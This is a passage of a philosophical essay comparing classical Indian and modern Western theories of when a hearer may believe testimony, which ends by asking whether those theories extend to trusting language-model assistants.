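A hearer could instead ignore the speaker's manner and look at their record, as Dignāga advised. But Dharmakīrti also objects that past truthfulness does not guarantee present truthfulness, since people who are trustworthy in some situations go wrong in others. More fundamentally, there is no necessary connection between a person's saying something and its being true.

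Dharmakīrti's demand for a necessary connection comes from his theory of inference. Smoke is good evidence of fire because fire produces smoke, so where there is smoke there must be fire. The fact that a bridge is down does not produce the sentence "The bridge is down" in the same way, because a speaker can say it whether or not it is true. The sentence does reliably come from her wish to say it, so Dharmakīrti allowed a hearer to infer that the speaker intends to express a certain content. If a villager says that the bridge is down, the carter may conclude that the villager means to tell him so, but not that the bridge is down or even that the villager thinks it is, because a liar also intends to express what he says.

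Jayanta found a weakness even in this modest conclusion. Graheli explains that Jayanta agreed that an utterance is an effect of somebody's intention and so is evidence of it. But a traveller who overhears a language she doesn't know can infer only that somebody means something. To infer that the speaker means to say *that the bridge is down*, she must already understand the words. Her understanding of the sentence therefore can't result from inferring that particular intention. Jayanta was right that understanding comes first, but Dharmakīrti could accept this and still deny that she learns anything about the bridge by understanding the sentence.

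If statements reveal only the speaker's intentions, people get very little knowledge from what others tell them. On Picascia's reading, Dharmakīrti still thought that a sensible person may act on a scripture that has survived critical examination, because someone who wants to reach a religious goal has no other way to proceed. Such a person acts reasonably without knowing that the scripture is true.

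Tillemans reads Dharmakīrti as friendlier to scripture than Picascia does. In the verses Tillemans translates, Dharmakīrti repeats Dignāga's claim that understanding based on authoritative words counts as inference. Since inference is a source of knowledge, this looks like an endorsement. But the same verse justifies the claim by saying that we would otherwise have no way to know such things. This fits Picascia's reading better, because having no other guide is a reason to follow scripture but not evidence that scripture is right.

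### Knowing and confirming that one knows

The Nyāya school defined testimony as the instruction of a reliable speaker. Uddyotakara, writing after Dignāga, considered an opponent who posed a dilemma for this definition. If the hearer must know that the speaker is reliable, the opponent argued, she infers the truth of the statement from his reliability, and testimony becomes inference. If she must instead know that the statement is true, she has to go and look, and testimony becomes perception.

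Uddyotakara replied that the definition requires neither. Under it, the hearer's knowledge comes from the words of a reliable person, but she need not have established anything about him. He thought this held equally for things the senses can reach and things beyond them.

Jayanta developed the reply some three centuries later by separating testimonial knowledge from confirmatory knowledge, which is knowledge that a given belief is itself knowledge. People gain confirmatory knowledge by checking the source or the fact. If a villager who has seen the broken bridge tells the carter about it, the carter knows that the bridge is down. If the carter later learns that the villager is honest and was at the river that morning, he also knows that his earlier belief was knowledge. In Picascia's translation, Jayanta writes that "verifying the speaker's credibility does not convert one's testimonial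 belief into knowledge".

Jayanta used Dignāga's verse to argue that a hearer must already have a belief before she can infer from the speaker's trustworthiness that it is correct. He accepted this inference, but said that without the belief there would be nothing for it to be about. He quoted the Mīmāṃsā philosopher Kumārila, who had observed that awareness arises in the same way from the words of reliable and unreliable people.

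A Buddhist could respond that in both cases the hearer only comes to understand the sentence, and would need a further reason to accept it. Jayanta denied this. He appealed to the experience that a person told the bridge is down usually comes away with a definite belief about the bridge, not a neutral thought about what somebody said. Modern scholars disagree about how far he meant to go. John Taber argues that Jayanta distinguished grasping what a statement means from grasping that it is true, whereas Matilal thought that Nyāya philosophers rejected any neutral stage of understanding before belief. Graheli sides with Matilal. Whoever is right about Jayanta, people plainly *can* understand a statement without believing it, as they do when they listen to someone they know to be lying. The more defensible Nyāya claim is that hearers normally accept a statement when they understand it, and fail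 to do so only when they have some particular doubt.

The distinction answers the charge that testimony is really inference, but it does not help the hearer tell knowledge from its imitation, which is the task of confirmation. Dasti (2013), in *Systematizing Nyāya*, a review of Stephen Phillips's book on the school, explains that doubt or an opponent's challenge prompts a person to check. She then looks for good qualities and faults in the source. Jayanta's examples for testimony are a speaker's benevolence and a speaker's deceitful nature, which Dharmakīrti thought anyone could hide. Nyāya philosophers had shown that a hearer does not always have to judge these qualities, but when she does, the task is as hard as Dharmakīrti said.

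### The patient and the student

Jayanta also argued that a general demand for confirmation would harm people. He described a sick man whose doctor prescribes a medicine. The man has no independent evidence that the medicine works, and he could get such evidence only by acquiring a good deal of medical knowledge. Jayanta said that if sick people made it a rule to doubt their doctors even when they had no reason to, they would stay sick longer.

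His other example is a student who opens an unfamiliar treatise. She reads in the first pages what it is about and what she will gain from it, but she has no proof that either statement is true. If she stopped to settle every such doubt, she would never finish a book, or even start one. By reading on, she will soon find out whether the treatise is any good.

These are strong arguments for acting on what people say, but weaker arguments that the patient and the student *know* what they have read or heard. Dharmakīrti could accept everything in them short of that claim, since he thought that sensible people act without knowledge. Picascia challenges him on this because he opened another work by declaring that right knowledge comes before the achievement of any human goal. She asks why people so often succeed when they act on testimony if it doesn't give them knowledge.

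A Buddhist could answer that an action's success depends on whether the belief behind it is true, even if that belief doesn't amount to knowledge. A man who correctly guesses which road leads to the river will arrive just as surely as a man who knows. If most of what people tell one another is true, most actions based on it will succeed on either theory. This answer is awkward for Dharmakīrti, who would have to soften his opening declaration, but Jayanta's appeal to everyday success does not rule it out.

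Uddyotakara had already faced another puzzle. If people act successfully only when they have grasped a thing correctly, and can tell that they have grasped it correctly only after acting successfully, they seem unable to begin. He answered that time has no beginning, which Taisei Shida takes to mean that people established the truth of their cognitions in earlier lives. Picascia points out that earlier lives would also have contained failures. Someone who mistook tin for silver in a previous life has at least as much reason to hesitate as to act.

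Jayanta's better solution was to make the need for confirmation depend on the subject. In ordinary matters people can proceed without it, because they will soon learn from experience whether they were right. He thought it hardly mattered how a belief gets its validity in such cases, and that it was best not to take a position. Religious matters are different because Vedic rites require a great deal of money and effort, no one can observe their results, and rival philosophers had argued that the Veda was unreliable. A sensible person whose confidence these critics had shaken would not perform the rites until she had confirmed that the Veda was true. In religious matters, then, Jayanta asked almost the same of the hearer as a Buddhist would have.

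He gives three reasons for the difference: disagreement has raised a doubt, no later experience will settle it, and a mistake would have serious consequences. These occur together in his examples, but they don't always. The woman with the two medicines has heard no disagreement, and her question is an ordinary empirical one. But she can learn from experience whether the combination is safe only by taking it, which might put her in hospital. Jayanta's student risks a few wasted days. Jayanta's patient is closer to the woman's position, except that he is already ill and has something to lose by waiting. People are excused from checking first because they will discover their mistakes later without much harm, and the woman cannot count on that.

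### Valid until something defeats it

Mīmāṃsā philosophers thought the search for confirmation was mistaken from the start, because they held that validity is intrinsic (*svataḥ*). On their view, any cognition, including one that comes from words, counts as knowledge unless something shows otherwise. Nyāya philosophers held that validity is extrinsic (*parataḥ*), so a person needs something further to establish it. In Freschi's example, a man sees his father talking. On the Nyāya view, he can confirm what he sees by hearing his father's voice, or by recalling that he has just passed an eye test and is standing close by in good light.

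In practice, the Mīmāṃsā and Nyāya schools both let a person believe what she hears until she has grounds for doubt. But a Mīmāṃsā philosopher would say that the validity of her belief is apparent even before she checks it, and that only its falsity would need separate evidence. A Nyāya philosopher would say that before checking, she may well have knowledge but does not yet know that she has it.

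The main argument for intrinsic validity is based on a regress. Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist sceptic of about the second century, had argued that if every piece of knowledge needs a knowledge source to certify it, then that source needs another, without end. Mīmāṃsā philosophers concluded that certification must be present from the start. Vātsyāyana denied that the regress arises. He observed that people sometimes certify a claim without certifying the source they used to do so, and that everyday life would come to a halt if they couldn't. Dasti mentions that Nyāya philosophers compared a knowledge source to a lamp, which lights up other things without anyone having to look at it, although someone who wants to inspect it can. On this view, checking ends when the doubt that prompted it is gone.

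Mīmāṃsā philosophers used the theory of intrinsic validity to defend the Veda, which they believed had no author. They combined the theory with the view that statements mislead only through some defect in a speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they regarded the Veda as primordial sound that ancient sages heard and memorised but did not compose. They concluded that no speaker's defects could have spoiled it, so what it conveys remains valid by default.

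This requires sentences to have meaning even though nobody ever meant anything by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Prabhākara's followers the view that a speaker's intention is irrelevant even in everyday cases, and that a parrot can give a hearer knowledge. This seems to conflict with Freschi's account, in which the same philosophers required a hearer to settle her suspicions about any human speaker before believing him. Perhaps they didn't require this for a parrot because nobody suspects a parrot of lying. Nyāya philosophers answered that anyone who learned that a statement came from a parrot would stop believing it. They agreed that the hearer understands something, because otherwise she would have nothing to check, but they classed the parrot's words as merely apparent testimony. They also insisted that the Veda's sentences, like any others, must have had a composer, and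 Udayana argued that God was the best candidate.

On the Mīmāṃsā view, the Veda has no author, which removes a source of accuracy as well as a source of error. Whether there is still any reason to expect it to be true depends entirely on intrinsic validity. The Veda is also protected by its subject matter, whatever its origin. Mīmāṃsā philosophers valued it as the only independent source on what people ought to do, above all in ritual, and no perception could contradict it there. But a belief that nothing could defeat would remain undefeated even if it were false.

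### When deception is common

All these philosophers knew that people lie, but much of their argument assumes a community in which most people do not. Suppose a traveller comes to a mountain town where three in ten of the people who advise strangers are liars. She can check what they tell her about the town, such as where the well is, but she cannot find out whether the pass ahead is open without climbing to it.

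Dignāga would have her find someone with a good record. Suppose she asks one man five questions about the town and he answers them all correctly. If the town's liars are careless and lie half the time about everything, only one liar in 32 would answer all five truthfully. The chance that this man is a liar falls from 30% to about 1.3%, and she has good reason to believe him about the pass. If the liars are careful and tell the truth whenever a stranger could catch them out, all of them would answer correctly. The chance that he is a liar is then still 30%, and his record gives her no more reason to believe him about the pass than she had before.

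Dharmakīrti's objections fit the careful liars exactly. But he rejected the inference in both towns, because a good record doesn't make it *impossible* in either town that the man is lying. By that standard, 30% is no different from 1.3%, and this town is no different from one where everybody is honest. A traveller who may act without knowledge still has to decide whose advice to act on. For that she needs the sort of evidence Dignāga recommended, and some idea of whether the people she is questioning know which claims she can check.

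Nyāya philosophers would say that a traveller who happens to ask an honest man learns that the pass is open, while one who happens to ask a liar does not, even if the two conversations are identical. Once either traveller hears about the town's reputation, she has a concrete ground for doubt and must look for confirmation. This seems right, but it doesn't help a traveller who has heard nothing. Jayanta defended her trust on the ground that people who act on what others tell them generally succeed, which would be much less true in this town. Similarly, a patient in a country full of quacks would do better to doubt his doctors, but he might be slow to find this out because many patients recover whatever they take.

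Nyāya philosophers had another argument for trust that does not depend on how honest people are. Dasti (2012), in *Parasitism and Disjunctivism in Nyāya Epistemology*, traces it through Vātsyāyana and Uddyotakara. Someone who mistakes a distant post for a man must have got the idea of a man, ultimately, from seeing real men. Error therefore presupposes correct cognition, just as counterfeit coins presuppose genuine ones. The argument shows that people cannot have been wrong about everything, but not that they are usually right, since a market can contain far more counterfeit coins than genuine ones. It also gives the traveller no reason to think that the advice she has just received is correct.

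A Mīmāṃsā philosopher who applied intrinsic validity to everyone's speech would let her believe the liar until something proved him wrong. In the case of the pass, she would not find out until she reached the snow. The Veda is supposed to be safe from liars because it has no author who could deceive anyone. Yet she would hear it from a reciter and learn from her teachers that nobody composed it, and in a town like this one she would have to ask whether her teachers were telling the truth.

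## What do modern theories of testimony ask of the hearer?

If the traveller in the town of liars knew nothing about the man she had stopped, she could still rely on what she had learned about people who give directions. David Hume thought that all trust in testimony rests on experience of this sort. In *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, he argued that nobody can perceive a necessary connection between a report and the fact it describes. Dharmakīrti had made the same point, but Hume drew a milder conclusion. He thought people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that people tend to remember what happened, prefer to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without these discoveries, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

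Because experience of witnesses is mixed, Hume thought a hearer should believe testimony by degrees. She should be doubtful if she has known a hundred favourable cases and fifty unfavourable ones, but fairly sure if only one was unfavourable. She should believe less readily when witnesses contradict one another, stand to gain, hesitate, or insist too forcefully. She should also consider how likely the event was before anyone reported it. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, even though he was wrong, because nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid.

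### The reductionist's calculation

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how probabilities should change with new evidence, makes this weighing exact. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 30% chance that the pass is open. She asks a guide who says "open" on 90% of the days when it is open and on 10% of the days when it is closed. Out of 100 days like this one, the pass is open on 30, and the guide says so on 27 of them. It is closed on 70, and he wrongly says "open" on 7. He therefore says "open" on 34 days and is right on 27 of those, or about 79%. In symbols, with p for "the pass is open" and S for "the guide says that p":

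P(p | S) = P(S | p) P(p) / [P(S | p) P(p) + P(S | not-p) P(not-p)]

= (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The guide's word raises her confidence this much because he says "open" nine times as often when it is true as when it is false. Another man might say "open" on 90% of *all* days because he likes to send travellers off happy. He too is right on 90% of the open days, but his word leaves her confidence at 30%.

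Her starting estimate matters too. If she had given the pass only a 1% chance of being open, the good guide would have raised that to about 8%. Hume's prince was in roughly this position. A second guide with the same rates who independently judged the pass open would raise her estimate from 79% to about 97%. If he were only repeating the first guide, her estimate would stay at 79%.

Reductionists think that a hearer's warrant comes from reasoning like this, even if she never does the calculation. Anti-reductionists accept the theorem but deny that a hearer needs the figures of 90% and 10%, or any evidence for them, before she is entitled to believe what someone tells her. They think she may believe the guide by default, and that information about the guide's error rate matters only when it gives her a reason to stop. They also question whether she could have got such figures except from other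 people.

### Has anyone checked enough reports?

C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book *Testimony* is the best-known attack on Hume's position, pressed this last question. He argued against global reductionism, the view that a hearer needs independent evidence that testimony *in general* is reliable. *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs* (Shogenji, 2006) quotes his complaint that nobody has done "anything like the amount of field-work" this requires. Many people have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood or a fair sample of their country's laws. A hearer who counts only what she has checked herself has too little evidence, and if she adds what others have checked, she is using testimony to support testimony.

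Hume may not have held the view Coady attacked. Axel Gelfert, in *Hume on Testimony Revisited* (2010), argues that the usual reading makes Hume too much of an individualist. On Gelfert's reading, Hume regarded acceptance as a natural response to testimony and let indirect evidence about human nature and society take the place of a personal record of checking. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* also finds Coady's interpretation inadequate and prefers Hume's account to Coady's own. Hume's remarks about memory and shame fit Gelfert's reading. But as Shogenji points out, people learn much of what they know about human nature from one another, so the dilemma arises again for the indirect evidence.

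Shogenji, who defends global reductionism, has a better reply. Suppose someone is learning French from people around her and guesses that "amer" means bitter. She can confirm this only if speakers tend to say "amer" when they taste things she too finds bitter. If they spoke falsely at random, she would never work out what the word meant. So the experience that teaches her the language also gives her evidence that its speakers are mostly truthful. She can treat their truthfulness as a hypothesis and test it together with her guess about the word, so she doesn't have to assume it at the start. Even a small child who understands what her parents say already has evidence of this kind.

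Shogenji adds that a hearer can confirm reports without checking them directly. If she hears that it is snowing in Maine, she can look for snow on the roof of a train from the north. Seeing it supports the hypothesis that people are generally truthful about weather and trains, because the snow is more likely if they are than if they are not. This holds even though she probably knows where the train came from only because someone told her, which makes the check look circular. Everyday life supplies many such observations. If she begins with 50% confidence in the hypothesis, and each observation is twice as likely if it is true as if it is false, one observation raises her confidence to 67% and five independent ones raise it to 97%.

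This answers the charge that hearers have almost no evidence, but it supports some kinds of testimony much better than others. Words like "bitter" and reports of snow concern things a learner can see or taste, or whose effects she soon experiences. A community could be very accurate about these things but badly wrong about the causes of disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related objection, that testimony is too varied for its overall reliability to mean much. For example, friends are excellent sources on what music they like but often poor ones on politics.

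### Trust as a starting point

Thomas Reid thought Hume's account got the order of events wrong. In his *Inquiry* of 1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argued that God had planted two matching principles in human nature. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth. Reid thought even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie, because people lie, as they take medicine, only for some further purpose. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others say.

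Reid's main evidence was that children believe nearly everything they are told and learn caution from experience. If people learned to trust from experience and reasoning, small children would trust least and experienced adults most. Reid also observed that nobody could establish trust by making a promise, because the hearer must already trust the speaker to rely on the promise.

A reductionist can accept all this as psychology and still ask what entitles anyone to follow the instinct. Reid's answer was that people are in the same position with their senses and with induction. They expect fire to burn tomorrow because it burned yesterday, no argument produced that expectation, and nobody calls them irrational for having it. The comparison has a weakness that Reid himself noticed. People sometimes deceive a hearer who understands them perfectly, whereas nature misleads only those who misread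 her signs. That is a reason to be more careful with speakers than with smoke. (Reid's claim that young children invariably tell the truth will also surprise many parents.)

For an adult with a lot at stake, Reid and Hume are closer than their reputations suggest. Reid allowed that reason sets limits to credulity as a person matures. He also thought the character, number and disinterestedness of witnesses can support testimony so strongly that its "native and intrinsic authority" is slight by comparison. They differ mainly over the hearer who has no such information about the witnesses. Hume would allow her only as much confidence as her general experience supports, while Reid would let her believe what she is told.

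Tyler Burge tried in 1993 to replace Reid's appeal to instinct with an argument from reason. He held that a person who understands what someone presents to her as true is entitled to accept it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. An intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and a rational source normally aims at truth. A hearer who understands a message therefore has some entitlement to believe it before she knows anything about who sent it. But rational people often have excellent reasons to lie. Burge could reply that he was describing only a default, and that lying departs from the ordinary use of reason and usually has some special explanation. That seems right about most conversation, but it is much less convincing about advertising, where there is always such an explanation.

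The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Burge among those who think that a hearer takes over the speaker's own evidence. On this view, if a friend proves a theorem and tells someone the result, the friend's proof supports the hearer's belief too. A case about two detectives is a problem for this view. Each says that there was exactly one thief, the first because his evidence shows that Steph acted alone, and the second because hers shows that Seth did. The person they tell seems entitled to believe that there was one thief, yet the two bodies of evidence, taken together, do not support that belief. One possible reply is that the hearer has the default entitlement whether or not the inherited evidence supports her belief, but this makes the inherited evidence less important.

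### Fricker's charge of gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker thinks that any such default licenses gullibility. In one of her examples, a reader knows nothing about an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. She has no evidence against him, so the default view allows her to believe him, which seems irresponsible. Jennifer Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the entry, but she has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or use the word "tigers" as we do.

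Fricker's own view is local reductionism. She requires the hearer to have reasons for trusting this speaker on this occasion, and gives up on showing that testimony in general is reliable. According to DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, Fricker thinks hearers get these reasons by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she said. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, she may be mistaken, or she may have seen them. The hearer should believe the report only if the best explanation includes the friend being both sincere and competent to judge.

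This can demand too much. A visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger the way to her hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies that she has evidence from the situation, even if she has little about the man. This is plausible, since most people know where the nearby hotels are and gain nothing by misdirecting a tourist. Psychological evidence that people are bad at spotting false statements is harder to answer, because a hearer who can't detect insincerity gains little by looking for it. Dharmakīrti similarly objected that hearers can't reliably recognize swindlers.

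Small children are another difficulty, since they learn from their parents long before they can assess anyone. Fricker suggested in 1995 that children may trust by default while they are developing, but that adults need reasons. Christopher Insole asked why adults don't then have to re-examine everything they accepted as children. A reductionist could reply that later experience has tested most of it, but this is Shogenji's global argument, which Fricker had hoped to do without.

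Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson try to defend the hearer's default right to believe against the charge of gullibility. They say that a hearer with this right must still watch for signs of unreliability, though she need not search for them. They imagine a woman named Smith, who accepts whatever she hears unless a buzzer goes off, which happens whenever someone tells her something unreliable. Smith is plainly not gullible, but she is safe only because her buzzer is accurate. If it went off at random, or never, the same policy would leave her believing the blogger.

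Fricker allows that a hearer may assume by default that a speaker is trustworthy on some subjects, provided the hearer keeps monitoring the speaker. Shogenji thinks this makes her view hard to tell apart from anti-reductionism. Reductionists and anti-reductionists now differ less over what a sensible hearer does than over what warrants her belief.

### What the speaker has to contribute

Lackey thinks both sides focus too much on the hearer. On her view, the hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must actually be a reliable reporter. The person who found the notebook has no positive reasons, so they don't meet the first requirement. The visitor has very modest reasons, but she can still learn the way to her hotel as long as the stranger knows it.

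One of Lackey's cases shows why the speaker's part cannot be enough. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, which Kevin knows to be true. But Quinn would have believed it even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking, so he does not seem to have learned it from Kevin in the right way. (Lackey measures the speaker's reliability by what he says, since in her other cases a speaker can pass on knowledge of something he does not himself believe.)

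Critics object that even the weak reasons Lackey requires of a hearer may be more than a three-year-old has, and that a requirement weak enough for a three-year-old to meet may not rule out trusting the blogger. Lackey can reply that this requirement was never meant to be enough on its own, because she also requires the speaker to be reliable, and an unreliable blogger is not. This is a good answer to the question of who has knowledge, but it is less helpful to a reader deciding whether to believe the blogger, since she cannot check whether the blogger is reliable.

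### A speaker's guarantee

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think the debate so far has treated speakers too much like instruments. On their assurance view, a speaker who tells someone that p invites her to trust him and guarantees that p is true. He intends her to gain a reason to believe p by recognising that intention. A fingerprint is evidence that a man was in the shop whether or not he meant to leave it, but an assurance gives a reason to believe a claim only because the speaker means it to. Moran and Hinchman conclude that an assurance is not a kind of evidence. They disagree with the Bayesian picture more deeply than Reid or Burge does, because the Bayesian calculation treats an utterance as evidence, like any other sign.

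The best-known objection is a case about an eavesdropper. A man tells his friend that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears him. Evelyn and the friend know the same things about the man and are equally good at judging what people say. He assured only the friend, yet Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to think that the shop is open. A defender can reply that only the friend can complain that the man let him down if the shop is shut, and only the friend can refer anyone who challenges his belief back to the man. But these differences concern what the man owes his friend, and they don't make the shop any more likely to be open.

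Critics add that the youngest children cannot recognise intentions about intentions, yet they learn from what their parents tell them. Paul Faulkner's related theory of trust better connects assurance with truth. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, explain that on Faulkner's theory a hearer depends on the speaker and expects this dependence to motivate him to be honest. Social norms support her expectation, because people who break trust lose their reputation and the benefits that came with it. This pressure makes testimony more likely to be true, and it also brings the theory back towards Hume, who listed shame among the reasons for believing witnesses.

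### The Indian schools and Lackey's two questions

Lackey sorts theories by whether a hearer needs positive reasons to gain knowledge from testimony, and by whether the warrant of that knowledge ultimately reduces to the warrant of other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. Freschi uses the same two questions to classify the Indian schools.

| Position | Are positive reasons needed? | Does the warrant reduce to other sources? |
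|---|---|---|
| Hume (as usually read), Fricker | yes | yes |
| Vaiśeṣika, Buddhist epistemologists, Prabhākara's followers on human speech | yes | yes |
| Reid, Coady, Burge, the assurance view | no | no |
| Kumārila's branch of Mīmāṃsā | no | no |
| Lackey | yes, but weak ones | no |
| Nyāya, as Freschi reads it | yes | no |
| Nyāya, as Picascia reads it | no | no |

The Indian reductionists resemble Fricker more than Hume. According to Freschi, they tried to turn each case of testimony into an inference and never argued from the general reliability of testimony.

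The two readings of Nyāya are harder to reconcile. Freschi (2013) observes that Western anti-reductionists usually claim a presumptive right to believe, which resembles the intrinsic validity that Mīmāṃsā philosophers accepted and Nyāya philosophers rejected. She therefore reads Nyāya as requiring something further, typically that the speaker is reliable, but she denies that the hearer uses this as a premise. On Picascia's reading, a hearer needs no evidence of the speaker's reliability as long as there is no counterevidence.

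Much of the disagreement seems to depend on Jayanta's distinction between knowing something and confirming that one knows it. Lackey's first question is about acquiring knowledge, and on that question Picascia's reading fits Uddyotakara and Jayanta better. Freschi's "yes" is correct about confirmation. Her reading would put Nyāya in the same position as Lackey, and Nyāya and Lackey do agree that a hearer's knowledge depends on the speaker actually being reliable. But Lackey would say that the finder of the notebook should not believe it even if the aliens were scrupulously honest, while on Picascia's reading a Nyāya philosopher might accept the finder's belief.

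### A source with no shared history

All these philosophers were writing about human speakers, or at least speakers with minds. Someone using an assistant for the first time understands its language perfectly but has never compared its answers with the facts. Suppose she has heard that some assistants are as reliable as the guide, affirming 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while others affirm half of each. If she has no idea which kind she has, she should use the average rates, 70% and 30%. The assistant's affirmation then raises the probability of a claim from 30% to 50%, whereas the guide's would have raised it to 79%.

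A reductionist would tell the hearer to find out which kind she has. Shogenji says his argument covers even Martians, because by the time people could interpret Martian speech, they would have seen enough of it match the facts to justify trusting it. The argument does not cover language models. A new user learned English from people, so understanding a model's answer gives her no evidence that the model is truthful.

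Someone deciding whether to trust a model has an advantage over Coady's hearer, who had to justify trust in *all* testimony without relying on anyone's word. Reports about the model from testers and other users are human testimony, so if she is entitled to believe people, she can use them without reasoning in a circle. Reductionism is therefore much easier to follow as a policy towards models than as a theory of testimony as a whole.

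Fricker's version is harder to apply, because the user would have to explain why the assistant produced this answer, and sincerity and competence are explanations designed for people. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. DuVall goes further and concludes that beliefs based only on a model's word are unjustified on reductionist, anti-reductionist and mixed theories, though a model can count as a credible *expert* under the right conditions. These conclusions are consistent if the right conditions include evidence of how well the model does in a field, because a user with that evidence is relying on more than the model's word.

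Reid's argument for trusting testimony by default depended on a shared human nature, in which an inclination to believe matches an inclination to tell the truth. People plainly have the first inclination when they read a model's fluent answer. For an anti-reductionist to extend the default to models, something in the way developers build them would also have to make true answers come more naturally than false ones. Training on text by mostly truthful people might do this to some extent, although the same text contains fiction and error, and later training rewards answers that raters liked. Whether training has this effect is an empirical question. An anti-reductionist could say that the user doesn't need the evidence herself, as a child doesn't need evidence about her parents, but somebody would have to have it before recommending the default to her.

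Burge's default looks easier to extend to a language model, since its answers are intelligible. But he took intelligibility as a sign of a rational source, and a program that predicts text might produce intelligible sentences without being rational. His defenders could trace the model's answer back to the rational people who wrote the training text. They would then have to show that a sentence assembled from many writers' words is likely to be true even when none of those writers asserted it.

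In their argument from social sanction, Álvarez and Espinosa maintain that testimony has its value within human social norms, and that generative AI stands outside them. A model does not care about its reputation, but the company that offers it does and can change the model, so sanctions might work indirectly. Users would have to notice wrong answers and trace them to the company, which would have to know how to correct them. Users are least likely to notice errors on questions they cannot check. This is also true when they rely on human experts, but other experts often catch those errors, whereas a model's private answer is seen by only one user. Fear of sanction also prevents lies more than honest mistakes, and many of a model's errors may be closer to mistakes.

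Dependence in childhood gives the weakest support. A child who refused to believe anyone until she had evidence could never learn a language or much else, so she has to trust people. An adult who consults a model already has a language, other sources, and a lifetime of practice in doubting people. The woman with the two medicines may have nobody else to ask tonight, but her need does not make the answer more likely to be right. A child's need does so only because her parents are mostly truthful and care about her.

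Lackey's theory needs the least adjustment to apply to language models, because neither of its conditions depends on human nature. It requires the user to have modest reasons for relying on the assistant, and the assistant to be reliable on the matter at hand. A user with no such reasons is in the same position as the finder of the alien notebook.

The assurance view fits language models least well, because it requires a speaker who intends to give the hearer a reason to believe. If the model has no such intention, someone else would have to give the assurance, perhaps the pharmacy chain whose name is on the screen. Otherwise, the user is at best in Evelyn's position, where what she reads may well be true but nobody has assured her that it is.

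## Can something without beliefs or intentions testify?

Nyāya philosophers discussed speakers who lacked the right beliefs or intentions, and Das describes two of their cases. In one, a parrot behind a door strings words together at random and happens to say "There is a pot in the next room" in the voice of the hearer's friend. The hearer believes this, and there is a pot. In the other, a man who thinks there is no pot tells the hearer there is one to deceive her. He is wrong, so she ends up with a true belief.

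### Gaṅgeśa and the parrot

Early Nyāya philosophers had to deny that the hearer gains knowledge in either case. Neither the parrot nor the deceiver is an āpta, since neither has found out the truth, and either could easily have led her into error. These philosophers treated inference in the same way. They held that a man who mistakes mist for smoke and concludes that there is a fire on the hill does not know this, even if there happens to be one.

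Gaṅgeśa could not simply repeat this verdict. He kept a version of his school's definition of knowledge as true awareness that does not come from memory, and the hearer's belief about the pot fits that definition. He gave two ways to reconcile the definition with the principle that knowledge needs a good cause.

The first, which he attributed to "those who know the tradition", makes God the reliable speaker. God has a part in causing everything, including the parrot's utterance, and God knows that there is a pot. When the parrot says something false, its words don't come from divine knowledge, because God has no false beliefs. This preserves the rule that testimony needs an āpta, but it makes God the speaker of every true sentence a parrot utters. It is also useless to a hearer, who would have to find out which sentences were true before knowing which ones came from God's knowledge.

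In Gaṅgeśa's own solution, the good cause is the semantic fitness of the sentence, or the hearer's correct awareness of that fitness, and the speaker's standing plays no role. He argued that a speaker's knowledge of what she says does not produce her words. In Das's illustration, a farmer tells her farmhand to bring the cow because she expects those words to make him understand something. This is enough to explain why she speaks, and a parrot can produce the same words without even that expectation.

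Das calls this position epistemic localism, because whether the hearer knows depends only on the sentence and the hearer. Gaṅgeśa accepted some odd results. In one commentator's example, a religious woman tells an atheist "Hari exists", meaning the god Viṣṇu. *Hari* can also mean "lion", and the atheist takes it that way and concludes that there is a lion. On Gaṅgeśa's view, the atheist gains knowledge from the sentence, though not the knowledge the speaker wanted to convey.

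Localism has a further problem, which comes from Gaṅgeśa's strong definition of fitness as the absence of any contradicting knowledge. God knows every truth, so every false sentence contradicts something God knows, and only true sentences are fit. The theory explains how the hearer's belief can count as knowledge, but gives her nothing to check except whether the sentence is true.

Stephen Phillips and Mukhopadhyay both deny that Gaṅgeśa credited these hearers with knowledge. Mukhopadhyay thinks a sentence must come from a speaker with the right qualities, while Phillips appeals to Gaṅgeśa's requirement that the hearer be aware of the speaker's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) likewise describes testimonial knowledge as triggered by a trustworthy expert's statement. Gaṅgeśa's definition of testimony seems to support them, since it mentions a true awareness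 that causes the utterance.

Das replies that a later commentator, Rucidatta, offered two ways around the requirement about intention. The requirement might apply only to other cases, or God might supply the intention that the parrot lacks. Das's stronger evidence is Gaṅgeśa's argument against the Mīmāṃsā view that freedom from defects is enough. Gaṅgeśa objected that the mistaken deceiver's sentence is a source of knowledge even though the deceiver has a defect. This objection makes sense only if he thought the hearer knows about the pot. Das's reading of these passages is more convincing, though it still fits Gaṅgeśa's definition awkwardly.

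Gaṅgeśa added that a parrot has no wish to deceive anyone, so if lacking such defects were enough, its false sentences would be sources of knowledge too. This is a good reply to the argument that a machine deserves belief because it has no motive to lie.

### Talking clocks and Lackey's speakers

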